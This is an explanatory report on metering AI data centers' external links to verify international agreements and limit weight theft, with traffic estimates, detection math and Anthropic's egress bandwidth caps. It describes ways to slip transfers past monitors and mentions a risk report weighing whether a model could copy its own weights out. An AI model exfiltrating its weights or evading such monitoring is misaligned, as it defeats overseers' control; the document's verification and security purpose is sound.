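# Monitoring the external network links of AI data centers to verify international agreements

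## What enters and leaves an AI data center

External-link monitoring is a proposed way to check whether AI data centers comply with an international agreement. An AI data center houses thousands of specialized processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), that train and run AI models. Cables connect the building to the outside world, and a device on those cables can measure the data passing through them. Monitors would look for a very large dataset coming in, a trained model going out, or steady traffic with another site that is training the same model.

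The operator runs the data center, and the verifier checks whether the operator complies with the agreement. Many papers call the operator the "prover", because it has to prove that it kept the rules. A declared facility is a data center whose existence, equipment and links the operator has reported under the agreement. An external link is any cable or radio path that carries data between the facility and the outside world. Engineers call traffic on these links "north-south", and the technical literature calls inbound traffic "ingress" and outbound traffic "egress".

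### Training, inference and synchronization

A large language model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets the weights. The model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a passage of text, and an algorithm called the optimizer adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. This cycle repeats over trillions of tokens. Inference means running the trained model to answer requests, which leaves the weights unchanged.

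A training run lasts weeks or months, and chips fail along the way, so engineers save checkpoints at intervals. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights, usually with the extra data that the optimizer needs to resume.

One GPU cannot hold a large model, and a single copy of the model would take far too long to process the training text. Engineers therefore spread each copy over many GPUs and run several copies in parallel, each on different text. To stay synchronized, the copies exchange gradients after each training step and all apply the same combined update. Gradients are the adjustments that each copy has computed from its own text. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the chipmaker NVIDIA arrange this traffic. The GPUs that jointly hold one copy exchange data many times within a step, so the fastest connections link them. The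 copies need to synchronize only once per step, so that exchange can use slower connections.

Even the slower connections inside an AI data center are fast compared with its external links. Fan and colleagues give 900 gigabytes per second for each GPU within a group of 72, and 100 gigabytes per second, or 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s), for each GPU between groups. A single GPU's connection between groups therefore has twice the capacity of a 400 Gb/s external link. Across the 12,288 GPUs of the largest run in the paper, these connections have the combined capacity of about 25,000 such links. Most training traffic stays inside the data center, so a meter on the external links measures only the data that the operator has to bring in, send out or share with another site.

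### How large the files are

For text, the size of a dataset follows from a rule of thumb:

dataset size ≈ number of tokens × 4 bytes

The number of bytes per token varies with the language and with the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model from the developer Motif Technologies, compares five tokenizers on the same sample and finds 3.3 to 5.7 bytes per token. English has 4.5 to 5.7, and computer code has about 4 or slightly less. Motif trained its model on 12.5 trillion tokens as counted by its own tokenizer, but the same text would come to more than 15 trillion with any of the other four, according to the report. At about 4 bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens are about 60 terabytes (TB, a trillion bytes). The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its largest 2026 model on 33 trillion tokens (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026), which is about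 130 TB.

These figures are for uncompressed text. Ordinary file compression shrinks text several-fold, so a verifier watching for 60 TB of incoming data could miss the same dataset compressed to 20 TB. Images and video are much larger than text and are already compressed. A billion photographs of one megabyte each take up a petabyte (PB, a thousand terabytes), as do a million hours of video at a gigabyte an hour.

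Trained models are smaller than the data that went into them:

size of the weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Training commonly uses two bytes (16 bits) per parameter for the working copy of the weights, but developers increasingly release models in coarser formats of one byte or half a byte. Many current models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of their weights for any one token. Running them still requires all the weights, so the size calculation must include every parameter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters but activates only 49 billion per token.

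Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), has 2.8 trillion parameters stored in a 4-bit format. At exactly half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 TB, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded the actual download as 1.56 TB, or 0.56 bytes per parameter. At 16 bits each, the parameters would take up 5.6 TB.

A checkpoint that allows training to resume is several times larger than the weights alone. Under Adam, a widely used optimizer, each parameter needs a 32-bit master copy and two 32-bit running averages of past gradients, for a total of 12 bytes. *TierCheck* (2026) also counts the 16-bit working copy, which brings the total to 14 bytes. *LLMTailor* (2026) gives an equivalent figure of at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model. The working copy need not be saved, since software can recreate it by rounding the master copy.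 Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, measured a checkpoint of about 2.0 TB for a model of 166.7 billion parameters, or 12 bytes per parameter. Some newer optimizers need less. Muon, which Motif and DeepSeek use for most of their weights, keeps one running average instead of two, so about 8 bytes per parameter should suffice.

An outbound copy of a model as large as Kimi K3 might measure anything from 1.6 TB, for the compact release, to 34 TB, at Adam's 12 bytes per parameter. The lower figure matters more to a verifier because an operator can leave out the optimizer's data. The model can run elsewhere without it, and training can continue without it too, although *LLMTailor* warns of large spikes or noisy updates when training resumes that way. The checkpoints that Tao and colleagues describe do not depend on how the weights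 were spread over the GPUs, so the receiving site can resume a run on a different arrangement of machines.

The volume of synchronization traffic also depends on the number of parameters. Motif's model has 314 billion parameters, and its copies exchange gradients at 16 bits per parameter, so one full set of gradients takes 628 gigabytes. Training on 12.5 trillion tokens requires at least 167,000 steps, with at most 75 million tokens per step. If Motif had split the run between two sites that exchanged full gradients at every step, each site would have sent the other about 105 petabytes, more than 1,700 times the size of the text dataset. Training methods that synchronize less often or compress what they send can cut this total drastically.

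### How long a transfer takes

The shortest possible time for a transfer is

time in seconds = 8 × size in bytes ÷ link speed in bits per second

| | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s | 100 Gb/s | 400 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 TB text dataset | 5.6 days | 13 hours | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 PB image or video dataset | 93 days | 9.3 days | 22 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 1 TB checkpoint | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes | 80 seconds | 20 seconds |

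Real transfers take longer, because other traffic shares the link and the network adds some data of its own, but a complete model can still leave over a fast link within minutes. A verifier who reads the meter only once a day would struggle to detect the transfer, because one terabyte spread over a day averages 93 megabits per second, less than a thousandth of the capacity of a 100 Gb/s link.

An operator can also deliberately spread a transfer over a longer period. Over 90 days, the 60 TB dataset needs only about 62 megabits per second, the speed of an ordinary home connection. Even with a bandwidth cap (an enforced upper limit on data per second) of 1 Gb/s, a link can carry 324 TB in a month, enough for five such datasets. Speed limits therefore work best against transfers that are both large and urgent, and step-by-step synchronization is the clearest case. Sending Motif's 628 gigabytes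 would take almost 13 seconds at 400 Gb/s and 84 minutes at 1 Gb/s, and the two sites would have to wait that long, or find other work for their chips, at each of 167,000 steps.

### What a link record can hold

A network tap is a device that copies or inspects the traffic on a link. What a verifier can learn from a tap depends on which of four levels of detail it records and how the operator encrypts the traffic.

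The simplest way to monitor a link is to count the bytes that cross it in each direction over some interval, such as a minute. Ordinary network switches already do this. Encryption barely changes the count, because an encrypted file is about as large as the original. The total sets an upper limit on what can have crossed the link in that time, but it doesn't show whether a terabyte was a model, a backup or a million conversations with customers.

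A flow record is a log entry for one connection that lists the network addresses of the two endpoints, the start and end times, and the byte count. With flow records, a verifier can distinguish a terabyte sent to one address from a terabyte split among a million users. Standard web encryption hides the content but not the addresses, which routers need to deliver the data. An operator can also hide the endpoints by sending many connections through one encrypted tunnel between two gateways. The log then contains a single large flow between the gateways and omits the machines behind them. An address may also belong to an intermediary, such as a commercial storage service, that later sends the data elsewhere.

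Packet headers provide more detail. Networks split data into packets, typically of up to about 1,500 bytes, and each has a header containing its addresses and length. Headers and arrival times together show the pattern of traffic on a connection. A file transfer runs mostly one way until it ends, while synchronization should produce bursts in both directions at regular intervals. Encryption alone does not hide packet lengths or timing. Operators can obscure them by padding packets or sending dummy data during pauses, but this increases the byte count, which a cap would limit.

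At the fourth level, the tap records the content itself or a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long, that does not reveal the data but can later prove they were not changed. Storing all the content is expensive, because a 400 Gb/s link in full use carries 4.3 PB a day. Encrypted content also looks like random noise to anyone without the key. A hash of it still has some value, because the operator can later hand over the stored data and the key, and the verifier can check that they match what crossed the link. Some proposed devices use this method. Placing the tap on the operator's side of the encryption equipment would remove the need for keys, but it would also expose customers' data and trade secrets to the device.

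Even if inspectors could read the traffic, they could miss weights or training data that an operator had encoded in harmless-looking inputs and outputs, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They add that a data center can generate synthetic training data internally, and would then not need to bring in a large dataset.

### Why an agreement would meter the links

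Most chips that run AI models can also train them, which creates a problem for any agreement that restricts training but permits inference. MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 report on verification considers an operator that claims its chips do only inference. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that regards powerful AI as a threat to human survival.) The *Summary* lists ways to test this claim, including checking logs of chip activity, re-running part of the work on trusted hardware, and classifying workloads by features measurable from outside, such as power draw and bandwidth.

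The three signals on the external links would suggest different breaches. Tens of terabytes of text entering a facility that has declared only inference would suggest preparations for training. Outbound weights would mean that a model has left the site where the verifier could track its use, and that someone may be running it on undeclared chips. Steady synchronization traffic between sites would point to a training run larger than any one site has declared. MIRI notes that close monitoring of large data centers gives cheaters a reason to spread a run over many smaller ones, and sites that share a run have to exchange updates somehow.

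Each signal also has innocent explanations. A new model's weights must enter every site that will run it, and companies keep backups in more than one place. The signals justify questioning the operator, but how strongly depends on what normal traffic looks like.

Baker and colleagues provide the most systematic account of where such evidence fits. They consider rules on AI work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months, and they divide verification into four tasks. The verifier must confirm that declared work was done as described, that the declared models, data and code have the required properties, that known data centers do no large undeclared work, and that nobody has a hidden data center. Six largely independent layers could serve these tasks:

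1. security features built into the AI chips;
2. network taps that intercept data exchanged between chips;
3. analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as power draw;
4. whistleblower programs;
5. interviews with personnel;
6. the work of national intelligence agencies.

Metering external links most resembles the second layer but is much weaker. Baker and colleagues describe taps inside the data center, between individual chips or between servers, racks and larger blocks of machines. These taps could sample the instructions and data that reach the chips, and the verifier would compare the samples with the declared work, though the paper calls this analysis an unsolved problem. Taps further from the chips have access to less of the traffic, and the paper suggests that they might serve better as a supplement to re-running samples of the work than as a guarantee of their own. A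 tap at the site boundary is even further from the chips. The paper also treats sorting workloads by high-level measurements as supplementary, because the information is too coarse to complete any of the four tasks.

Monitoring devices are easier to install on a data center's external links than inside it. Full coverage inside could require a device for every chip, or millions in total, and the connections closest to the chips are proprietary and hard to modify. A site has far fewer external links than chips, and those links use standard equipment. Flow records might also help find hidden data centers, which taps inside a known building cannot do, if the records show heavy traffic with an address that no operator has declared.

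All of this applies only to links that have a meter. The protocol that Baker and colleagues sketch for taps needs separate assurance that no significant amount of data travels by another route. They suggest providing it through inspections, cameras, physical barriers and sensors. Whistleblowers and interviews could also help, since the people who lay an undeclared cable could reveal it.

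## What byte counts can reveal at a 200,000-GPU site

How much a transfer stands out depends on the site's normal traffic, which operators of AI data centers rarely publish. The *CoreWeave* page in PeeringDB, a public directory of networks, lists the large AI cloud company's traffic level as "Not Disclosed". In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya (2026) had no measurements from the edge of a site and instead estimated the traffic from the number of tokens the chips can produce.

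### Estimating normal traffic

Cankaya starts with a standard block of 32 servers with eight GPUs each, or 256 GPUs. The speeds come from DeepSeek, which in early 2025 disclosed how it served its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek splits inference between two groups of servers. "Prefill" servers process the incoming request, at about 73,700 input tokens per second each, and "decode" servers generate the answer, at about 14,800 output tokens per second each. In the proportions that DeepSeek used, the block has 6 prefill and 26 decode servers:

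26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 output tokens per second

Chat services usually stream an answer in small pieces. In the common format that Cankaya uses as an example, the single word "Hello" travels in a message of 228 characters, most of them labels such as the model's name and the time. Rounding up to 250 bytes per token gives the outbound traffic of the block, and 200,000 GPUs make about 781 such blocks:

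385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 MB/s ≈ 0.77 Gb/s

781 × 0.77 Gb/s ≈ 600 Gb/s

For inbound traffic, Cankaya gives only the figure for one block, in a footnote. A prompt arrives in one piece, with little packaging, so the text itself makes up most of it:

6 × 73,700 tokens per second × 4 bytes ≈ 1.8 MB/s

Multiplied by 781, this comes to about 11 Gb/s of inbound traffic, or about 120 TB a day. The site would send out 6.5 PB a day, 54 times as much. The site-wide inbound figure and the comparisons below are calculated here from Cankaya's inputs and do not appear in the research note.

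### The three signals against the estimate

At 600 Gb/s, a 1 TB checkpoint equals about 13 seconds of normal outbound traffic. Incoming data is harder to hide because much less traffic normally comes in. A petabyte of images equals more than eight days of normal inbound traffic, and a 60 TB text dataset equals 12 hours.

Whether an extra 12 hours' worth of data looks unusual depends on how much the daily totals vary. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a standard deviation of 5% and that each day varies independently of the others. A transfer of fixed size, spread evenly over several days, then exceeds the expected total by

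total volume ÷ (daily standard deviation × √days)

standard deviations. A flow that continues at the same daily rate grows more visible with time:

daily volume × √days ÷ daily standard deviation

The table uses the first formula for the checkpoint and the datasets and the second for synchronization. The synchronization rows are based on the Motif-sized run from the previous section, in which each of two sites sends the other 105 PB. Over an assumed 90 days, each site sends an average of 1.2 PB a day, or 108 Gb/s.

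| Signal | Share of a normal day | Excess after 1 day (standard deviations) | Excess after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB checkpoint, outbound | 0.015% | 0.003 | 0.0006 |
| 60 TB text dataset, inbound | 50% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 1 PB image dataset, inbound | 840% | 170 | 31 |
| Synchronization at every step, outbound | 18% | 3.6 | 20 |
| Synchronization at every step, inbound | 980% | 200 | 1,100 |
| Synchronization cut a hundredfold, inbound | 10% | 2 | 11 |

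With an alarm threshold of three standard deviations, chance would trigger each meter about once in two years. The checkpoint never comes near the threshold. The text dataset easily exceeds it if it arrives in one day, but not if the operator spreads it over a month. Synchronization is the easiest signal to detect. It moves as much data in as out, so it stands out more on the inbound meter, where traffic is normally low. Some training methods weaken this signal by synchronizing infrequently, but a verifier can recover some of it by adding up small excesses over weeks.

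### How real traffic differs from the estimate

Cankaya calls the 600 Gb/s "minimum traffic for maximum inference use" and allows for a hundred times as much when calculating the cost of monitoring equipment. Several measurements help show which parts of the traffic estimate are unreliable.

The outbound figure depends heavily on how the text is packaged for sending. Bouazizi (2026), in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, analyzes tests for 3GPP, the body that develops mobile network standards. Streamed answers took 398 to 440 bytes per output token, and requests took 4.4 to 5.4 bytes per input token. At those rates the site would send about 1,000 Gb/s and receive 12 to 15 Gb/s. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief for another verification method, gives a far lower outbound estimate. Its appendix, which the company generated with Anthropic's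 Claude, assumes that a rack of 72 newer GPUs produces about 100,000 output tokens per second but sends only 1 to 2 MB/s of text. For 200,000 GPUs that is 22 to 44 Gb/s. At 250 bytes per token the same racks would send about 560 Gb/s, so packaging explains nearly all of the difference between this estimate and Cankaya's.

A verifier could take advantage of this by having the building send bare 4-byte token numbers in bulk to a gateway elsewhere, which would add the packaging. Outbound text would drop to about 10 Gb/s, and a 1 TB checkpoint would then equal 14 minutes of normal traffic instead of 13 seconds.

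The inbound figure depends on what the meter counts. In one of the tests that Bouazizi describes, a 144-byte instruction to an AI agent came to 3,817 bytes at the network level, which includes packet headers and the short acknowledgments that computers return when data arrives. The 200,000-GPU site produces about 300 million output tokens per second. If users' computers returned a 40-byte acknowledgment for each token, the acknowledgments would add 96 Gb/s of inbound traffic, almost nine times as much as the text of the prompts. A meter that counts only the contents of packets would exclude this traffic.

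DeepSeek's totals suggest more inbound text than Cankaya's method does. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces DeepSeek's figures for one day in February 2025, when an average of 226.75 servers handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens. Scaled up to 200,000 GPUs, this gives about 430 Gb/s outbound and 25 Gb/s inbound. Users sent 3.6 input tokens for every output token, whereas the split into 6 prefill and 26 decode servers implies a ratio of 1.15. At the higher inbound rate, the 60 TB dataset equals about five hours of inbound traffic instead of 12.

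Newer chips raise the baseline further. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100*, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a peak of 1,376 tokens per second per GPU, and the firm's *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives 15,868 for a later NVIDIA chip. If demand kept pace, a site with 200,000 of the newer chips might send about 7,000 Gb/s, and a 1 TB checkpoint would equal little more than a second of that traffic.

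Text requests also produce the least inbound traffic. Lucid Computing estimates that image-heavy requests would bring 30 to 60 MB/s into each rack. Across 200,000 GPUs, that is 670 to 1,330 Gb/s, at least 60 times the text estimate, and a petabyte would equal only two or three hours of this traffic. Uploaded video has a similar effect. In the tests that Bouazizi analyzes, requests to interpret a video clip were about 300 times larger than the answers in the main series.

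For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps and call on other software, the evidence is mixed. Kundu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Native 6G for Distributed Intelligence* that shopping agents and general-purpose agents sent more data toward the model than they received, counting only the contents of requests and responses. Bouazizi, using network-level counts, reports that a personal assistant sent about 176 kB and received 354 kB per turn. It sends that much because it includes the accumulated conversation, its standing instructions and its tool descriptions. Some of this traffic went to websites rather than the model. Even so, a data center with that ratio would take in 300 Gb/s for every 600 Gb/s it sent out, which would make both a text dataset and a petabyte of images much harder to notice.

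Image and video output creates roughly as much outbound traffic per GPU as streamed text. In Cankaya's own experiments, a fast image generator produced about 300 times more data per GPU-hour than a language model, but the packaging around streamed text increases its size by a factor of the same order of magnitude. A GPU generating video in real time, at a gigabyte per hour of footage, would send 2.2 Mb/s, compared with an estimated 3 Mb/s for streamed text.

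Maintenance can cause larger unexpected transfers. If each of the site's 25,000 servers fetched a 20 GB software update from outside, 500 TB would come in, which is more than eight text datasets. If the site fetched one copy and distributed it internally, the meter would record only 20 GB. An off-site backup of a checkpoint is harder to deal with, because it produces the same byte count as the removal of a model.

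The best public measurements of bulk traffic to AI companies come from Backblaze, a cloud storage company whose customers move data between its servers and "neoclouds", companies that rent out computers for AI. *Network Stats for Q2 2026* (Backblaze, 2026) reports that traffic with neoclouds at one point in Backblaze's network ran at 200 to 350 Gb/s in May 2026. These figures combine both directions and an unknown number of sites, so they cannot confirm the estimate for any one building, but they do show that storage traffic can far exceed the 11 Gb/s of prompts. In a sample hour from the same report, Backblaze sent 71 to 74 Gb/s to one unnamed network, which is fast enough to move 60 TB in less than two hours.

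Such traffic also doesn't stay within 5% of its average. Backblaze's outbound traffic to the largest cloud companies varied between 50 and 150 Gb/s throughout the month. Even "hosting" traffic, which Backblaze classes as predictable, rose from 75 Gb/s to more than 125 Gb/s inbound during May. A verifier who adds up traffic above a fixed baseline over 30 days would mistake this kind of steady growth for a large hidden transfer. If the baseline instead follows recent traffic, an operator can raise it by gradually increasing traffic before starting a violation.

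### Narrowing the count

A single total byte count for the whole site is therefore a poor way to detect models leaving the site, and it can miss datasets too if the site's traffic is varied. Monitors can fix this by dividing the traffic into smaller streams whose normal behavior is easier to predict.

An agreement could require user requests, administration and bulk storage to use separate links. Some data centers already physically separate some of these networks, and Cankaya notes that separation simplifies monitoring because their traffic volumes differ by orders of magnitude. A transfer of a few terabytes would go unnoticed in user traffic but could stand out on an administrative link that normally carries commands and logs.

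Counting bytes by destination helps for the same reason. Backblaze uses a similar measure, bits per network address, and reports in *Network Stats for Q1 2026* (2026) that neocloud transfers involve few addresses and very large flows, while traffic with consumer internet providers is spread over many addresses. Suppose a customer of the AI site normally receives 10 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 3 GB. Sending that customer a 1 TB checkpoint over 90 days adds 11 GB a day, which more than doubles the normal amount and would exceed the three-standard-deviation threshold on an average day. Splitting the checkpoint among 10,000 such customers adds only 1.1 MB a day to each, too little to distinguish from normal variation.

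Large flows to one destination are not always suspicious. At 250 bytes per token, a terabyte is 4 billion output tokens, which would cost a business customer $8,000 at Cankaya's assumed price of $2 per million. Storage providers move far more. CoreWeave's PeeringDB entry sets 50 Gb/s as the minimum traffic for a private connection with another network. At that rate, a partner sending data in one direction would transfer 540 TB a day, and a 1 TB checkpoint would take less than three minutes. Legitimate traffic can also come in bursts that resemble the signals a verifier looks for. Backblaze's *Network Stats for Q3 2025* links sharp spikes in AI traffic to copying datasets and saving checkpoints.

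For these flows, the verifier needs the operator to declare the time, destination, size and purpose of each bulk transfer. The verifier would then subtract the declared transfers from the metered traffic. The remaining traffic should be small and steady, so that an undeclared terabyte stands out. Subtraction cannot reveal a false label, such as "backup of customer files" on a set of weights. Cankaya's proposal addresses this by having the tap record hashes of the content.

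### Detection rates and false alarms

Network security researchers have studied a closely related problem, detecting stolen data as it leaves a company. Powell (2019), in *Malicious Overtones*, tested a method that uses only the bytes sent and received over time. Software learned one machine's normal traffic over days or weeks. It then classified the machine's traffic with each outside computer as normal or as theft, based on the balance between bytes sent and received, the regularity of the transfers and how densely they filled the period.

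Powell added simulated thefts and set the software to raise false alarms on 2% of normal relationships. Thefts with unusual byte counts were easy to catch, so the reported detection rates cover only those whose average volumes blended in with normal traffic. On an office workstation, which mostly receives data, the software caught roughly three quarters or more. On an email gateway it caught between 45% and 72%, depending on how the thief varied the timing and size of the transfers. On a busy web server it caught about half when the transfers were regular and about a fifth when their timing varied.

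Like the web server, an inference site sends out much more data than it takes in and serves many outside computers. Powell concludes that checking traffic as it leaves the network is too late to detect theft from such machines reliably, and recommends watching internal traffic from the main data stores to the outward-facing servers. In an AI data center, that would mean putting a meter between the storage that holds the weights and the machines that answer users.

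A 2% false-alarm rate would also produce about 500 false alarms in two weeks, or 36 a day, from the web server alone, which had 24,964 relationships in that time. More specialized detectors can do better. *Detecting Data Exfiltration through I2P Anonymity Networks* (2026) describes a two-stage system. The first stage picks out traffic that uses I2P, a network that conceals who is communicating with whom, and wrongly flags only 0.006% of other traffic. The second stage separates data theft from ordinary use of I2P. It caught 2,339 of 2,519 thefts, or 93%, but also flagged 12.6% of the legitimate sessions.

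Even a false-alarm rate of 0.006% is too high for alarms on individual connections at a large AI site. Cankaya assumes 10,000 requests per second for 100,000 GPUs, which would mean 1.7 billion requests a day for 200,000 GPUs. If each request counted as a connection, a detector with that rate would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day. Checking the daily total for each destination instead would raise far fewer alarms, and ignoring totals below a minimum size would remove most of the rest.

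An alarm on the ratio of inbound to outbound traffic makes more sense for hourly or daily totals than for second-by-second readings of single sessions, which would set it off constantly. *MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) recorded nearly 10,000 sessions with AI services and found that the share of data flowing toward the user ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the type of task and its stage.

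### Sites used only for training

A site that only trains models sends no answers to users, so its external links should carry much less traffic. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on the network traffic of language models, lists datasets, checkpoints, logs and administration as the traffic between a training cluster and the systems around it. Much of this traffic may never leave the building, because the storage is often on site.

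*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes such an arrangement at a 504-GPU cluster. Training data and checkpoints travel over a dedicated network to a storage system of about 2.25 PB, enough for 37 text datasets of 60 TB each. Once a dataset is in storage, the GPUs can read it repeatedly without using an external link.

A training run needs little inbound data relative to its length. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a Japanese cluster of about 800 GPUs whose designers planned for training on 300 billion tokens in four months. At 4 bytes per token, that is 1.2 TB, an average of about 1 Mb/s. Even the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's largest 2026 model would average 136 Mb/s over 90 days, about 1% of the inbound estimate for the inference site.

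A site with no users sends so little traffic that an outbound copy of a model would stand out. If logs and administration came to 100 Mb/s, or 1.1 TB a day, sending a 1 TB checkpoint in one day would almost double the total. Byte counts are therefore most useful for detecting the removal of weights from this kind of site.

Many sites run both inference and training. DeepSeek reported that it moved servers from inference to research and training at night, when demand was low. Outbound traffic would fall during those hours, and a verifier who also measured power use could ask why busy chips were producing so few answers. An operator could hide the drop by sending meaningless text to an accomplice. At 250 bytes per token, this takes few resources because the text can be generated without GPUs.

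### Training data that never crosses the link

Baker and colleagues raised the possibility that a site could generate its own training data. At the estimated throughput of 300 million output tokens per second, the 200,000-GPU site would generate 15 trillion tokens, the equivalent of the 60 TB dataset, in about 14 hours. With 1% of its chips, it would need 58 days. The inbound meter would not record this text because it would move only between the GPUs and internal storage.

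Text written this way may be less useful than a varied collection of human writing, and producing it requires a capable model on site, which an inference site has by definition. An inference site also receives human writing as prompts, which come to 120 TB a day on the estimate above. That is twice the size of the text dataset, although much of it repeats earlier parts of the same conversations. The operator could keep the prompts and train on them, or have an accomplice submit a particular dataset in pieces as ordinary requests. The inbound count would look normal if these requests replaced genuine ones.

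## Anthropic's limits on outbound traffic from systems that hold model weights

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, already limits outbound traffic to protect its model weights from theft. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. This is the main publicly described case of a company using such a limit.

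The method relies on the size of the weights. A large model takes up terabytes, so a low speed limit stretches the theft over hours or days. This gives security staff time to notice it, and Anthropic's systems can block traffic when bandwidth use looks unusual. The limit still applies to an intruder who has already defeated the passwords and access controls. Anthropic expected "over time" to reach rates so low that a thief would struggle to finish before being detected, which implies that the first limits were not that strict.

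### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives more detail. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a tier of protections in the company's safety policy for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 was that capable and applied the protections as a precaution. The protections include more than 100 security controls, many of which follow established practice elsewhere, but the company describes the bandwidth limit as more unusual and experimental. The limit was not among the planned ASL-3 controls that Anthropic published in October 2024.

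Before engineers can set a limit, they have to know what normally leaves the network and by which routes. Anthropic says that working on the limits forced it to understand its own data flows and improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Operators under an agreement would need the same information to declare their links and normal traffic accurately. Anthropic also sees the limits as a step toward airgapped networks, which have no outside connections, in case it eventually has to keep its weights on them.

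Anthropic did not publish the rates, the alarm thresholds or any results from attempts to get a model past the limits, so an outsider cannot calculate how long a theft would take. It acknowledged that its security controls in general had "exceptions and bypasses" that it still needed to reduce.

Later documents add little about the limits themselves. In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic lists them first among ten notable controls and says that they make removing "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". The April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, uses the same wording. In that report, Anthropic also considers whether the model could copy its own weights to an outside server. It rates its weight security, other blocking measures and monitoring together as only a "weak" mitigating factor. It relies more on its judgment that the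 model is unlikely to try and could do limited harm if it succeeded. The rating does not show how much the bandwidth limits contribute.

Anthropic's list of ten controls still included the limits in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company document of the same name. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls and did not identify which six.

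In May, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. In its October update to the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it reported building prototypes of air-gapped working, mainly to measure how much productivity would be lost rather than to test physical security. Anthropic now plans to run some inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

### How long it takes to remove a model

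The earlier formula for transfer times also applies here if the link speed is replaced by the cap minus the capacity used by normal traffic. The table assumes no normal traffic, which is the best case for the thief. It uses the sizes of Kimi K3 given earlier and adds a hypothetical 2-bit version.

| Copy of the model | 10 Mb/s | 100 Mb/s | 1 Gb/s | 10 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full training checkpoint, 34 TB | 315 days | 31 days | 3.1 days | 7.6 hours |
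| 16-bit weights, 5.6 TB | 52 days | 5.2 days | 12 hours | 75 minutes |
| 4-bit release, 1.56 TB | 14 days | 35 hours | 3.5 hours | 21 minutes |
| 2-bit weights, 0.7 TB | 6.5 days | 16 hours | 93 minutes | 9 minutes |

Halving the number of bits per parameter halves the time needed to upload the weights, so whoever sets the cap has to base it on the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) indicates that compression makes stealing weights easier and recommends strict upload limits.

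The cap also depends on how long a theft could go undetected. If security staff need a week to discover one, the cap must stay below 74 Mb/s to keep the 16-bit weights from leaving in full, below 21 Mb/s for the 4-bit release and below 9 Mb/s for the 2-bit version. Detection can take longer than that. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, contractors at data-labeling companies obtained a key in April 2026 that let them use Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody reached the weights. A bulk transfer might trigger an alarm sooner than the misuse of a key, but one that went unnoticed for two weeks could send 1.5 TB at 10 Mb/s.

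*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) considers capping the total amount of data that leaves a data center instead of its speed. If only 10 GB leaves, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used. A quota of 100 GB a month would still allow short bursts of fast traffic, but sending out the full 4-bit release would take more than 15 months. The earlier sources the paper cites for this kind of limit include a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND.

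Neither kind of cap is easy to apply to a site that answers users. The 200,000-GPU site in the previous section sends an estimated 600 Gb/s of streamed text, and a cap above that level would let the 4-bit release out in about 20 seconds. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes compressing the text, which would allow a much lower cap because language compresses much better than weights do. If compression reduced each output token to 4 bits, the site's 300 million tokens per second would need 1.2 Gb/s. At a cap of 1.2 Gb/s, a thief would need the full capacity for 2.9 hours to send out the same release, and every customer would stop receiving answers. If the cap were 10% above normal traffic, a thief who used only the spare capacity would need 29 hours.

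The paper also suggests stricter limits for more capable models. The strongest model would answer questions from a weaker "gateway" model, sending only a few bits at a time, and the gateway would write the full text for the user. Only the gateway would need a fast connection to the outside.

Engineers could also limit each server's outbound traffic separately. At DeepSeek's rate of 14,800 output tokens per second, a server needs about 30 Mb/s for streamed text, or 0.47 Mb/s if it sends only 4-byte token numbers to a gateway. At the lower rate, one server would take 305 days to send the 4-bit release, but 305 compromised servers could send it in a day, so the site still needs a limit on total outbound traffic.

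### Which attackers the limits are meant to stop

ASL-3 aims for high protection against criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and ordinary employees. Anthropic excludes state programs that target it specifically and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic widened the second exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated the protections. Until then, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

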